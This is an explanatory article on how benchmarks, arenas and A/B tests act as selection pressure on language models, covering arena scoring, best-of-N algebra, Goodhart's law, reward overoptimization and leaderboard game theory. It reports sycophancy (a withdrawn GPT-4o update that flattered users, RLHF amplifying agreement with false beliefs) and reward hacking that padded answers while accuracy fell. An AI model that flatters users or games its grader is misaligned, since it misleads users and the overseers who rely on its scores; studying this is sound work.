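# Benchmark and leaderboard competition as selection pressure on AI models

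## How tests and user metrics decide which AI models survive

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI make many more versions of these models than they release, and they choose among them largely by measurement. Engineers test the candidates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also watch leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by benchmark score or users' votes. They may also run an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the users' ratings and usage. The version that performs best tends to be released, and it often becomes the starting point for the next one.

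Using test scores and user metrics to decide which models to keep is a kind of selection, loosely like a plant breeder choosing among seedlings. The strength of this selection and the behaviours it favours depend on how developers build models and how the tests turn answers into ranks.

### How a model is made, and why there are so many versions

Most companies keep the details of how they build their models to themselves, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate stages of a family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The larger size has 32 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes.

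In pretraining, the first stage, the training program feeds the model text from web pages, academic papers and code, about 5.5 trillion word fragments for the larger Olmo. After each batch, the program adjusts the weights to make the text that actually came next slightly more probable. Pretraining and the two shorter stages that continue it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but makes a poor assistant. For example, the Nvidia base model that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from in *RSI Arena* had never learned to stop at the end of an answer.

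Post-training then shapes how the model answers and behaves. Olmo 3 first imitated good example answers and then learned from pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, receives a grade for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earns high grades.

Developers produce many versions at this point because nobody can work out the right settings in advance. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge this about reinforcement learning, and they ran every post-training stage several times. For the first stage, they trained four copies of the model in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. They then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging checkpoints (saved states of the model) and confirming which one to carry forward. Each candidate is a variant,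 meaning one of several versions that differ in training data, settings or stage of training.

Developers make many choices even earlier, before the large model exists. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, because a large training run costs too much to repeat. Very small models only guess on hard mathematics and coding questions, so their scores can't be used to tell good training data from bad. The team instead measured, as a proxy, how much probability the small model gave to the text of the correct answer. It also dropped benchmarks whose random noise hid the differences between candidate recipes.

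Developers do not always keep the model with the best overall scores. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists several merged checkpoints alongside the single checkpoint that the model's developers built on. That checkpoint had the best English results in the list and the worst German ones, and seven of the merges had a better average rank. In each language, all the listed checkpoints were within 0.3 percentage points of one another on accuracy. With gaps that small, always choosing the top scorer would have meant choosing partly on noise.

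### The inner loop and the outer loop

Two easily confused processes shape a released model. The release of Grok 4.1, a chatbot model from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows the difference between them.

According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality and helpfulness. These qualities have no answer key, so xAI had other AI models grade the answers. This is the inner loop, the training process that adjusts a model's weights step by step. People design the grading but don't approve each adjustment.

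From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI sent preliminary builds of the model to a growing share of its users without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons against the version already in service. The new model won 64.78% of them, and xAI released it to everyone on 17 November. This is the outer loop, in which developers repeatedly choose which variants and training methods to keep, release and build on. xAI did not say in its announcement how many builds it tried, so outsiders cannot tell how much selection took place.

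OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process. The company tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one candidate. The candidate goes through benchmark tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety checks and a small A/B test. OpenAI calls its benchmark tests a proxy for usefulness, but the proxy can fail. In April 2025, the company launched a GPT-4o update based on good test results, but the update flattered users and OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

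### What selection requires

Selection requires that candidates vary, that some are more likely to survive than others, and that the next generation inherits whatever helped the survivors. The simplest case of differing survival is best-of-N selection, in which a developer makes N candidates, scores them all and keeps the highest scorer.

Huang and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole cycle on a small scale in the autumn of 2026. Ten AI agents each post-trained the same Nvidia base model for six days, choosing their own data and methods, and each nominated a checkpoint to enter. Visitors compared the ten models blind. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and trained that model for three more days. The organisers eliminated nobody, so selection took place only among each agent's own checkpoints, but variation and inheritance were both clear.

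In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. The model trained by the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median answer length of 61 tokens. After the agent received the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens, and the model's rating deficit against Nvidia's own post-trained version shrank from 207 points to 35. The ratings already adjust for length and formatting, so padding alone cannot explain the improvement unless the adjustment is poor. Benchmark scores typically changed little.

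Selection pressure is the degree to which a trait changes a variant's chance of being kept, released or built on. If a developer kept the models that won votes like these, length would be under strong pressure. Another test would favour a different trait. For example, human voters ranked the model with the best score on a mathematics competition eighth out of ten.

A new model can inherit the weights of an earlier one that was selected. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a "checkpoint lineage" of speech recognisers, in which version 7 starts from the weights of the selected version 6. The Olmo team likewise made Olmo 3.1 by continuing its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days. A training method can also survive. The Olmo team tried out its data on small, disposable models, then used the recipe they helped to choose to train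 the 32-billion-weight model.

A developer can also keep or abandon a whole model family, meaning all the models that descend from a common design or base model. This matters for traits that come from pretraining. If every variant of a base model shares a trait, choosing among the variants will not remove it. Only replacing the family with a rival that lacks the trait will.

### How votes become an arena score

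An arena is a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described its method and announced the release of 100,000 votes. Counting each model's wins would be unfair, since some models meet stronger opponents than others. The arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that, as *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes, chess and Go federations also use to rank players. It gives every model A a single score R_A and assumes that

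$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The expected split of votes between two models depends only on the difference between their scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a 400-point gap means odds of about ten to one in favor of the higher-scoring model. With a 100-point gap, that model should win 64% of the votes.

Grok 4.1's stronger mode entered the arena's text ranking in first place with 1483 points, 31 ahead of the best model from any other company. xAI called this "a commanding margin". Putting 31 into the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.0775)), or about 0.544, so the leader would win about 544 of a thousand votes between the two models. A model can rank first even if users prefer it by a margin that a single user would hardly notice. By the same formula, Grok 4.1's 64.78% win rate against its predecessor on xAI's own traffic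 would correspond to a gap of about 106 points.

A program calculates the scores from the votes using logistic regression, which finds the set of scores that makes the recorded results most probable. A tie counts as half a win. Two models that have never been matched against each other still get comparable scores through the opponents they share.

Whoever runs the arena can change which traits its ranking rewards. Adding terms to the formula for differences in length and formatting gives a model less credit for long, heavily formatted answers. Arena has shown this adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. In the first round of the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the adjustment cut the lead of Nvidia's own model over the best agent-trained one from 21 points (1182 to 1161) to 1 point (1095 to 1094).

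The formula also assumes, probably wrongly, that one score per model is enough. If voters tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of single scores can reproduce their choices. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) presents evidence that Chatbot Arena's votes violate this assumption, and cites a separate analysis by Xing (2026) that found the same. The ranking still has some value, but small gaps between scores deserve even less trust than the arithmetic suggests.

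### How benchmarks came to steer the field

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2026) describes benchmarks as a method that worked before anyone could explain why. The method is to split the data in two, let people do anything they like with one part, and rank their models on the other. In an earlier essay with the same title, written for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt traces the practice to the late 1950s and says it became popular in the late 1980s.

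In 1987 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran its first benchmark on turning speech into text. The most advanced AI systems of the day could not beat statistical methods that people thought of as dumb. That result helped to bring on a long slump in AI funding, according to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt. DARPA's speech programme also led to TIMIT, an influential collection of test recordings (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). Drawing on the field's own histories, *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes how frequent scoring made "hill climbing" possible. Researchers could change a system a little, measure it, and keep the change if the score rose, which was an early form of the outer loop.

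ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, led researchers to adopt neural networks, much as the speech test had led them to adopt statistical methods. An eight-layer network beat all other entries by a wide margin in 2012, and the field soon switched to neural networks. Recht, in *Benchmarking Culture*, says the contest is why researchers use them today instead of other methods, though he jokes about attributing so much to a single cause.

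Hardt calls benchmarks the mistake that made machine learning. Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept test data hidden, but they put it on the internet and tuned their models against it for years. Even so, models that did better on ImageNet also did better on other image collections, and they kept their order even on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection. Their scores did not carry over, so Hardt considers rankings, not measurements of ability, the main scientific product of benchmarks.

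That record may not hold for language models. They train on much of the public internet, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material that resembles the test. Their rankings also average over many tasks, and according to Hardt's Max Planck Institute essay, adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top. Popular tests also become less useful over time. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as clearly saturated. Developers now also have a strong incentive for benchmaxxing, slang for spending effort on a benchmark score in ways that do not improve general ability.

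### What rides on rank

Benchmarks began as a way to help customers choose computer hardware, and AI companies still use them to sell their products. When Musk's SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, it included a chart of benchmark wins over Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the announcement, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) repeated the claim. Hardt's Max Planck Institute essay says that chief executives recite their company's score on one multiple-choice test to shareholders, and that an underdog's success on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets around the world. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says that Chatbot Arena has enormous influence on the press, the industry and academic research, and that benchmarks in general affect who gets funding.

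Recht recounts that Facebook dismantled its AI division after a model did poorly both on evaluations and with users, then spent $14 billion on new talent. His account is polemical, and other motives surely played a part. None of these sources measures how many customers a leaderboard rank brings in, and Recht expects buyers to judge by experience and price. Still, companies act as though rank matters and spend money to improve it. Lambert (2026) notes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, even though the field knows well how to do it.

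It is less clear what developers get for the money. A developer who privately tests many variants on an arena and publishes only the best result, a practice that Singh and colleagues document, may raise its score without changing the model much. A developer who keeps whatever users like and trains the next version from it may change the model's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways across situations, including untested ones. This raises the questions of whether the pressure changes how models behave or mainly what developers report, and whether it is any stronger than the pressure on people, whom schools and employers also choose by test scores, credentials and performance reviews.

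## How much picking the best of many candidates can change a model

A developer who tests 27 variants and keeps the top scorer will usually report a higher score than one who tests a single variant. Part of the difference arises because the winner is probably a better model than the average candidate. Another part arises because the winner is especially suited to that particular test, and the rest is luck. The size of each part can be worked out with simple algebra.

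Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in a single month, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

### What goes into the winning score

Write each candidate's score as

$$S = Q + G + \varepsilon$$

Q is general quality, which would show up on any fair test. G is gain specific to this test, such as a habit of writing the long answers its voters like. The last term is noise, the luck of which questions or voters came up. Suppose the three vary independently across candidates, each with a normal distribution (the bell curve).

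If scores are normally distributed, the best of N candidates will on average score i(N) standard deviations above the mean, where i(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Most of the benefit comes from the early candidates, since i(N) is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and only 3.24 for a thousand.

How much of that rise is quality? Among the candidates, each extra point of score goes with Var(Q)/Var(S) extra points of quality on average, which is the slope of the regression line. The winner's score is up by i(N) times σ_S, the standard deviation of the scores, so its expected quality is up by

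$$\Delta Q = i(N)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\sigma_S}$$

The same formula holds for test-specific gain and for noise, with the variance of each in the numerator. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a component that varies slightly more than the others accounts for much more of the rise.

This example uses standard deviations of 10 points for quality, 15 for test-specific gain and 10 for noise. These figures are invented but not outlandish for an arena scale. The variances add up to 425, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 20.6. The first row of the table shows the result when the developer keeps the best of 27 candidates, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

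| Case | Rise in score | Quality | Test-specific gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 27 | 41.2 | 9.7 | 21.8 | 9.7 |
| Best of 1,000 | 66.8 | 15.7 | 35.4 | 15.7 |
| Best of 27, noise halved to 5 | 37.4 | 10.7 | 24.0 | 2.7 |
| Best of 27, test-specific spread cut to 5 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |

The winner's score rises by about 41 points, of which about 10 are quality, 22 are test-specific gain and 10 are luck. Less than a quarter of the apparent improvement would carry over to a different test. Trying a thousand variants increases all three parts but leaves their proportions the same. Collecting more votes to reduce the noise adds one point of quality and more than two points of test-specific gain. With 27 variants, quality rises most when the test offers less to exploit (last row), even though the reported score rises least there.

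If all 27 variants come from one base model and share most of their training, their quality may vary little compared with the noise, in which case the winner is decided mostly by luck. The normal distribution is also a favourable assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. With normal errors, selection is merely inefficient. But if very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution), a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scorers.

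### Traits that nobody measured

Selection also moves traits that the test does not score, as long as they tend to go together with the score. If the relation is linear, a trait T shifts by

$$\Delta T = i(N)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,S)}{\sigma_S} = i(N)\,\rho\,\sigma_T$$

Here the covariance measures how much the trait and the score vary together, ρ is the correlation between them, and σ_T is the standard deviation of the trait. Suppose that flattery is unrelated to quality but has a correlation of 0.5 with test-specific gain, because voters like it. In the example above, its correlation with the whole score is then about 0.36. Keeping the best of 27 candidates raises flattery by 0.73 standard deviations, even if the developer never considered flattery. A model at that level flatters more than about 77% of the candidates do.

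Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a version that needs no normal distribution. They study a model that writes N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. For any behaviour g that can be given a number,

$$\Delta g = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\;U^{N-1}\right)$$

where U is the share of possible answers that score no higher than the given one. The same algebra applies if the candidates are whole models drawn independently from some pool. As N grows, the power N − 1 puts nearly all the weight on the very top of the ranking, so what matters is which traits are common among the best scorers. A trait can be slightly unpopular on average and still gain from heavy selection, if a few of the candidates that have it score extremely well.

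The paper's worked example is sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper derives a matching covariance rule for reinforcement learning against a learned reward, so the inner loop amplifies the trait under much the same condition. Neither process can amplify a trait that doesn't vary. For a yes-or-no trait, the shift under reinforcement learning is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the original model's answers that show the trait, so there is no shift if all or none of them show it. In the experiments, learned rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested.

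### Gains over several rounds

The calculation so far covers one choice. When the winner becomes the parent of the next set of variants, the gains can add up, and breeders of plants and animals have long had a formula for this. The breeder's equation is usually written R = h²S, but since S already stands for the score here, call the selection differential D:

$$R = h^2 D$$

D is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, R is how far the next generation's average moves, and h² is the heritable share of the variation. In the example, a new model that starts from the winner's weights inherits the winner's quality and test-specific gain, but not its luck. So h² is 325/425, or 0.76, and the new model inherits about 31 of the 41 points.

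If each round produced 27 variants spread evenly around the previous round's winner, five rounds would add about 48 points of quality and 109 points that apply only to the test. Luck in the final winner's score would bring the reported rise to about 167 points. An unmeasured trait such as flattery would also rise by 0.73 standard deviations per round.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran real loops and found that they do worse than this. Small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four rewrites, the program scored them on a selection set, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on another 600 questions that the loop never used for selection. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment tests only the selection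 step.

The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the instruction they were meant to replace. Most random changes to something that already works make it worse, so more rewrites of a good instruction fall below it than above it. When 16 questions were used for selection, the winner's true advantage over its rivals was between 1 and 51% of its measured advantage. This percentage is in effect a direct measurement of heritability (h²).

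Reusing the same questions also lets luck carry over between rounds. An instruction that happens to suit 16 particular questions will keep suiting them, and its descendants may too, whereas luck on a fresh test disappears in the next round. In the main, pre-registered experiment, the loops' final scores overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. When a newer model started from an already competent instruction, measured scores in the 16-question loops rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks in the planned runs, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

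A larger selection set did not always produce real progress. With one, the 1.5-billion-weight model gained 24 points instead of 14 on a question-sorting task, but it made no reliable gain on school mathematics. Hu and Tang also describe an extreme case in which the candidates in a round do not truly differ and every change does slight harm. Real performance then gets steadily worse, even though each accepted change is measured as an improvement.

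### How little information one choice carries

One can also measure selection by the information it uses. A bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and choosing one candidate out of 27 takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved that this quantity limits how far selection can inflate a result. If the choice uses I units of information about the noise, the average bias is at most

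$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

with I in natural units, where one bit is 0.69. For 27 equal candidates the limit is 2.57 standard deviations, somewhat above the 2.00 that the choice actually yields.

Training uses far more information than picking the best of many candidates. Reinforcement learning yields roughly one bit per episode, meaning one attempt and its grade, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an account of experiments by the company Thinking Machines. One run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each therefore yields about 320,000 bits. The 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, yield at most 5.3 million bits, about a million times as much as one choice among 27. A million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users would carry at most a million bits. Pretraining uses far more than either kind of feedback. The Oxford Martin AI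 Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of capacity for each of some 10 trillion fragments of training text.

The number of bits the outer loop supplies is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour, so the loop could matter even if that number is small. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same puzzle one level down, in training itself, where reinforcement learning looks very inefficient next to pretraining yet still works.

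For the outer loop, the bound limits the shift as measured in standard deviations, but the inner loop determines how large a standard deviation is. For example, two variants might differ only in their training reward, with one rewarded for correct answers and the other for approving clicks. Choosing between them takes only one bit of information, but each has already been through millions of updates toward its own reward, so they may behave very differently. If the developer keeps the winning reward for the next model, the same choice affects millions more updates. Choosing among 27 nearly identical checkpoints takes more information but may change almost nothing.

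The number of variants is a weak measure of selection pressure. It matters more whether the variants' weights differ only by chance or because the developer trained them with different methods and rewards, and whether the developer trains later models the same way as the winner.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures this covers into four kinds.

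**Regressional error** arises because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors, as in the algebra above. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks and re-ranked all 173 entries on each sample. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the researchers estimated that about 0.9 points of that was luck. Seven of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Regressional error is usually the mildest kind, since anyone who knows its size can subtract it, as Xu and colleagues do.

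In **extremal** Goodhart, strong selection pushes candidates into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. On a benchmark with an AI model as judge, longer answers may be better over the usual range of lengths, so the judge's preference for length is harmless at first. Once developers select hard for high scores, the answers become far longer than any in the judge's training data, and the extra length is padding. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind is harder to anticipate because the problem doesn't appear in typical candidates.

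In the causal case, the developer acts on the measure, or on something that feeds into it, and breaks the measure's link with the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in test-taking raises their marks and makes those marks a worse guide to what they know. An experiment by Singh and colleagues may be an example. They raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. If the model's general ability did not rise to match, the training made ArenaHard a worse guide to that ability.

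In the **adversarial** case, someone with different aims responds to the measure. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. A company that wants to rank near the top of an arena has a different aim from the arena's users, who want an accurate ranking. Meta's testing of 27 private variants is an example if the purpose was to publish only the best score, though people disagree about how much such testing inflates arena scores.

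These kinds of error overlap in practice. A company that publishes the luckiest of its 27 scores produces a regressional error for an adversarial reason. Distinguishing them still helps in choosing a remedy, because a longer test reduces the effect of luck but does little to correct a judge that overrates padding and does nothing to change a company's motives.

### When more selection makes the answers worse

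If the errors are normally distributed, regressional error alone can't make a model worse. In the formula for ΔQ, which assumes normal errors, quality always rises with N, though by less than the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same point about learned rewards, but also shows that quality can fall.

The three OpenAI researchers needed to measure the true quality of a great many answers, and human ratings would have cost too much. Instead of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights. A reward model predicts how much people will like an answer. The researchers used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict the results. They then optimised a GPT-3-era language model against a proxy, using either best-of-N selection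 among answers or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

In both cases the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. The gold score R then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

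The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the harm sets in. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. They attribute the eventual fall mostly to extremal failure, which happens when the answers leave the range the proxy learned from. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

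Picking the best of N candidates gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N from the original model. That is 2.3 for 27 candidates and 10 for 60,000, so choosing among 27 is light pressure by the standards of Gao and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is loose because they selected single answers, while the outer loop selects whole models. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same gain. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model affected the gold score the same way as stopping early.

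These models are old and small, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. In that study, correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites a proof that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-N.

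Accuracy can also fall early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning on legal questions raised a proxy reward while accuracy on 320 held-out questions dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

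Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

They tested the part of the rule about data with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in a few noisy settings. Taken at face value, the rule means that 500 times as much data raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. It also means that the distance a developer should let a model move from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the data, because beyond that distance the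 model can learn nothing more that is useful from the proxy and may start to exploit its errors.

Their theory treats the whole process as using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many independent normal draws, which is almost the same calculation as the one for the 27 variants. Both include the square root of a logarithm because i(N) grows at about that rate.

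## Why developers keep tuning to rankings: game-theory models

A developer who gains from a high rank must decide how much effort to put into getting one, and the best amount depends on what rivals do. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Developers can settle into an equilibrium if the leaderboard has one, but otherwise at least one of them always has a reason to change course. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) worked out when a leaderboard has an equilibrium and when it does not.

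### The leaderboard game

The players are a benchmark designer, who sets the rules, and several developers, who respond to them. Developer i has a model of quality θ_i, meaning general ability. The developers know each other's qualities, but the designer does not. Each developer then chooses an effort e_i, the amount of training aimed at this one benchmark. The score v(θ_i, e_i) depends on both, and the reward R depends only on the model's place in the ranking. With c(e) for the cost of effort, the developer's utility is

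$$U_i = R_{\mathrm{rank}(v_i)} - c(e_i)$$

The rewards represent the benefits of a high rank, such as users and attention. By assumption, effort raises the score without changing quality, so all effort in this game is benchmaxxing.

In a hypothetical example, developer A's model would score 70 without tuning and developer B's would score 68. Either developer can add a point for $1 million, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and ties go to the model with the higher untuned score. If neither spends anything, B can take first place for just over $2 million and come out almost $8 million ahead. A then spends a little to retake the lead, and the two keep outspending each other until A has spent $8 million and reached 78 points. B would now have to spend more than $10 million to gain $10 million, so it is better off spending nothing. But if B spends nothing, A's $8 million is wasted,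 because its model would win without tuning. A therefore cuts its spending to zero, which lets B take first place for just over $2 million again, and the cycle restarts.

Chen and colleagues prove that with any number of developers, the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody spends anything. They first show that in an equilibrium a worse model can't outrank a better one. The developer in last place is therefore paying for effort that brings no reward, and should stop. The next developer up then stays ahead without effort and should stop too, and the argument continues to the top. Zero effort is stable only if overtaking the next model up never pays. For every rank r below the top, this requires

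$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

where the left side is the cost of just overtaking the model above and the right side is the extra reward. If the condition fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium.

The paper's theorem that current benchmarks lead to games without an equilibrium applies only where scores are close and a high rank brings large rewards. The abstract omits these conditions, which may be common at the top of popular leaderboards but do not hold everywhere.

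It also covers only pure strategies, in which each developer picks one definite level of effort. If the developers can randomise, the example does have an equilibrium. Each spends nothing one time in five. Otherwise A spends a random amount up to $8 million and B a random amount between $2 million and $10 million. On average they spend $8 million between them competing for a $10 million prize. A company that can't see its rival's budget is in much the same position as one whose rival sets its budget at random, even though real companies don't do that. Chen and colleagues think the main danger is endless tuning, more than a stable but wrong ranking. In this example the ranking is also unreliable, because the worse model finishes first 48% of the time.

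### Giving every model the same training first

Chen and colleagues study a remedy called tune-before-test. The designer trains every submitted model on the same task-specific data, by an amount Δ, before scoring it. The score becomes v(θ_i, Δ + e_i), so a developer's own tuning adds to training that every model receives. Because training on a task brings diminishing returns, the next point costs more. If the shared training raised the cost of a point from $1 million to $6 million and left A two points ahead, B would have to spend $12 million to win $10 million, so neither developer would tune.

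The theorem needs four conditions:

- The cost of effort rises without limit, and each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before.
- At equal effort, a better model scores higher.
- Extra effort never lowers a score, but it helps less and less, and the score eventually levels off.
- The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a better one does not shrink as the target score rises.

Under these conditions, the effort needed to overtake never falls as Δ grows. Once Δ is large enough that no developer would gain by overtaking a neighbour, zero effort is the only pure equilibrium and the ranking matches the order of quality.

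The conditions don't guarantee that any Δ is large enough, though. A better model can lead at every level of training while its lead shrinks towards zero, so the lead alone doesn't support Chen and colleagues' inference that better models also have higher ceilings. If all the models approach 100% with enough training, the weaker one may need the same extra effort however large Δ is, and the shared training then deters nobody. Tune-before-test needs a benchmark on which better models keep a clear lead even after long training.

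Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, seems to be such a benchmark. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on it, using size as a stand-in for quality, and fitted a curve to each model's scores. Without shared tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing it would take at least 384,668 extra steps, or about three million examples. That figure is calculated from the fitted curves, and where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in its height changes the result enormously. It is safer to conclude only that changing the ranking would take far too many steps to be worthwhile.

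Much less shared tuning might be enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that if moving up one place were worth 1,000 steps of effort, about four shared steps would deter overtaking even for the pair hardest to stabilise. Their formula gives the amount only up to a constant factor, so four is a rough guide at best.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) provides broader evidence that shared training makes rankings more consistent. The researchers fine-tuned 61 open models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it.

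All of those models were open and had at most 14 billion weights. To tune a closed model, the designer needs its owner's cooperation or must trust the owner to tune it honestly. The strongest models are closed, so the remedy is hardest to apply to the models whose rank probably matters most. Many influential benchmarks also come without training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that needs no training data and brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together, but the evaluator still has to train the models. The result measures how good a model can become after adaptation, which is more useful to a company that plans to adapt a model than to someone who will use a chatbot as it comes.

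Tune-before-test also doesn't stop developers from entering many variants in the hope that one gets lucky. For arenas, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes that each company rank its own models and that the arena never score a model above one its maker ranked higher. A weak variant then gains nothing from a lucky run of votes. But companies may have a reason to misreport their rankings, because if a company's better model has an unlucky run, the rule also lowers the score of its second model, which might have won a narrower leaderboard.

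### Hiding the test

An evaluator can also keep developers from knowing what to tune for. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses a game between one evaluator and one developer. In this game, training for a task produces real improvement on that task, but the developer neglects everything else. The evaluator doesn't know all the tasks that matter to the public, so no published, fixed set of tasks can guarantee the best model for the public.

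Suppose instead that the evaluator waits until the developer has committed to a model and then draws one task at random. The developer's best response is to do well on average across the tasks it thinks might come up. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, these can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. The public's loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the real importance of the tasks, where B is the most that two models can differ on any task. So the method works well only when the developer has a good idea of what matters and thinks the evaluator does too.

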